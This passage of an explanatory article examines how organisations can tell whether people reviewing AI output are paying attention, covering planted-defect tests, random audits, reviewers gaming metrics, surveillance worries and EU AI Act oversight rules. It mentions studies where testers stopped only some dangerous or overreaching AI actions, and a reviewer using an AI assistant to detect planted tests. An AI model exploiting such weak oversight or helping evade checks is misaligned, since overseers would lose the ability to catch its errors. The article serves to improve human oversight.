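Two experiments also suggest that people catch more bad requests when they see them more often. Anthropic's testers each faced one dangerous command in a session and stopped about 14% of them. People in the simulated day each faced seven overreaching actions and stopped about 60%. The tasks and dangers were so different that frequency may have had nothing to do with the gap, but there is no reason to expect the higher rate from people who encounter one bad request a month.

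The extra defects help a team that mainly wants to keep people alert, but they introduce error if the team wants to measure normal attention. Planting only one defect per 1,000 unflagged changes would disturb normal conditions much less, but collecting even 20 results would then take 20,000 changes.

People may also learn to recognise the tests, because a planted change might have an odd author, arrive at an unusual time or contain a mistake nobody on the team would make. Even suspecting a test can change how people review. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that after failing a task in the first round, they thought "there might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly in the second. It would help to ask people how they spotted each planted defect, retire any they recognised as a test, and track the real defects that reach users. If the catch rate on planted tests rises while just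 as many real defects get through, people have probably learned to spot the tests.

Instead of planting errors, a team can have a second person reread a random sample of approved changes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends both auditing AI output this way and injecting errors. The audit finds real problems under normal conditions, but at a rate of one serious defect per 442 unflagged changes, even a perfect second reader would have to read thousands to find more than a handful. The second reader will also miss some, particularly if the first reader's approval reassures them.

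### Working to the measure

Any of these signals becomes less useful once reviewers' pay or reputation depends on it. Reviewers judged on dwell time can leave the page open while they do something else. Those judged on override rates can improve their rate by accepting wrong suggestions, which damages the code. Those judged on planted tests may look only for the kinds of defect that tests usually contain, or have an AI assistant scan each change for anything that looks planted. Using an assistant this way would do less harm if it also found real defects.

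Measuring reviewers by speed may discourage them from reading carefully. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened each file would have looked slow on it, though a scorecard isn't a bonus, and Cigna says its doctors had no incentive to deny claims. Elaine Duffus of the compliance company Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for getting through a process quickly will probably defer to the AI.

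Monitoring attention can also turn into surveillance. An employer can already tell from logs of clicks and times when someone takes a break or has a bad week. Eye tracking and heart-rate sensors collect far more personal information, but in the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues they added little, and their signals couldn't reliably distinguish success from failure. An employer would have trouble justifying that intrusion.

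Coney suggests sharing the results of planted tests anonymously with the whole team. This reduces the pressure to cheat, and the team's total is more reliable than any individual's score. But a person who needs help may not get it. As a compromise, each person could see their own results privately while managers see only the total. Staff should also know that tests take place, though not when, because a team that discovers secret tests may start treating every strange change as a test, even a real attack.

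### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logs for high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require proof that the overseer was paying attention. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum reading time or catch rate.

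Under Article 12, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The required logs mostly trace what the system did. The Act specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A company could therefore keep every required log without knowing whether its overseers read anything. The logs would show a complete set of approvals from someone who must approve every output and does so as a matter of routine, but Faas and colleagues argue that such a person provides no oversight.

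These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027. For AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, lawmakers moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. An AI reviewer that comments on ordinary business software would usually fall outside both groups. However, the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance, so if a company used AI to score how attentively its engineers read warnings, the scoring tool could face stricter rules than the AI reviewer.
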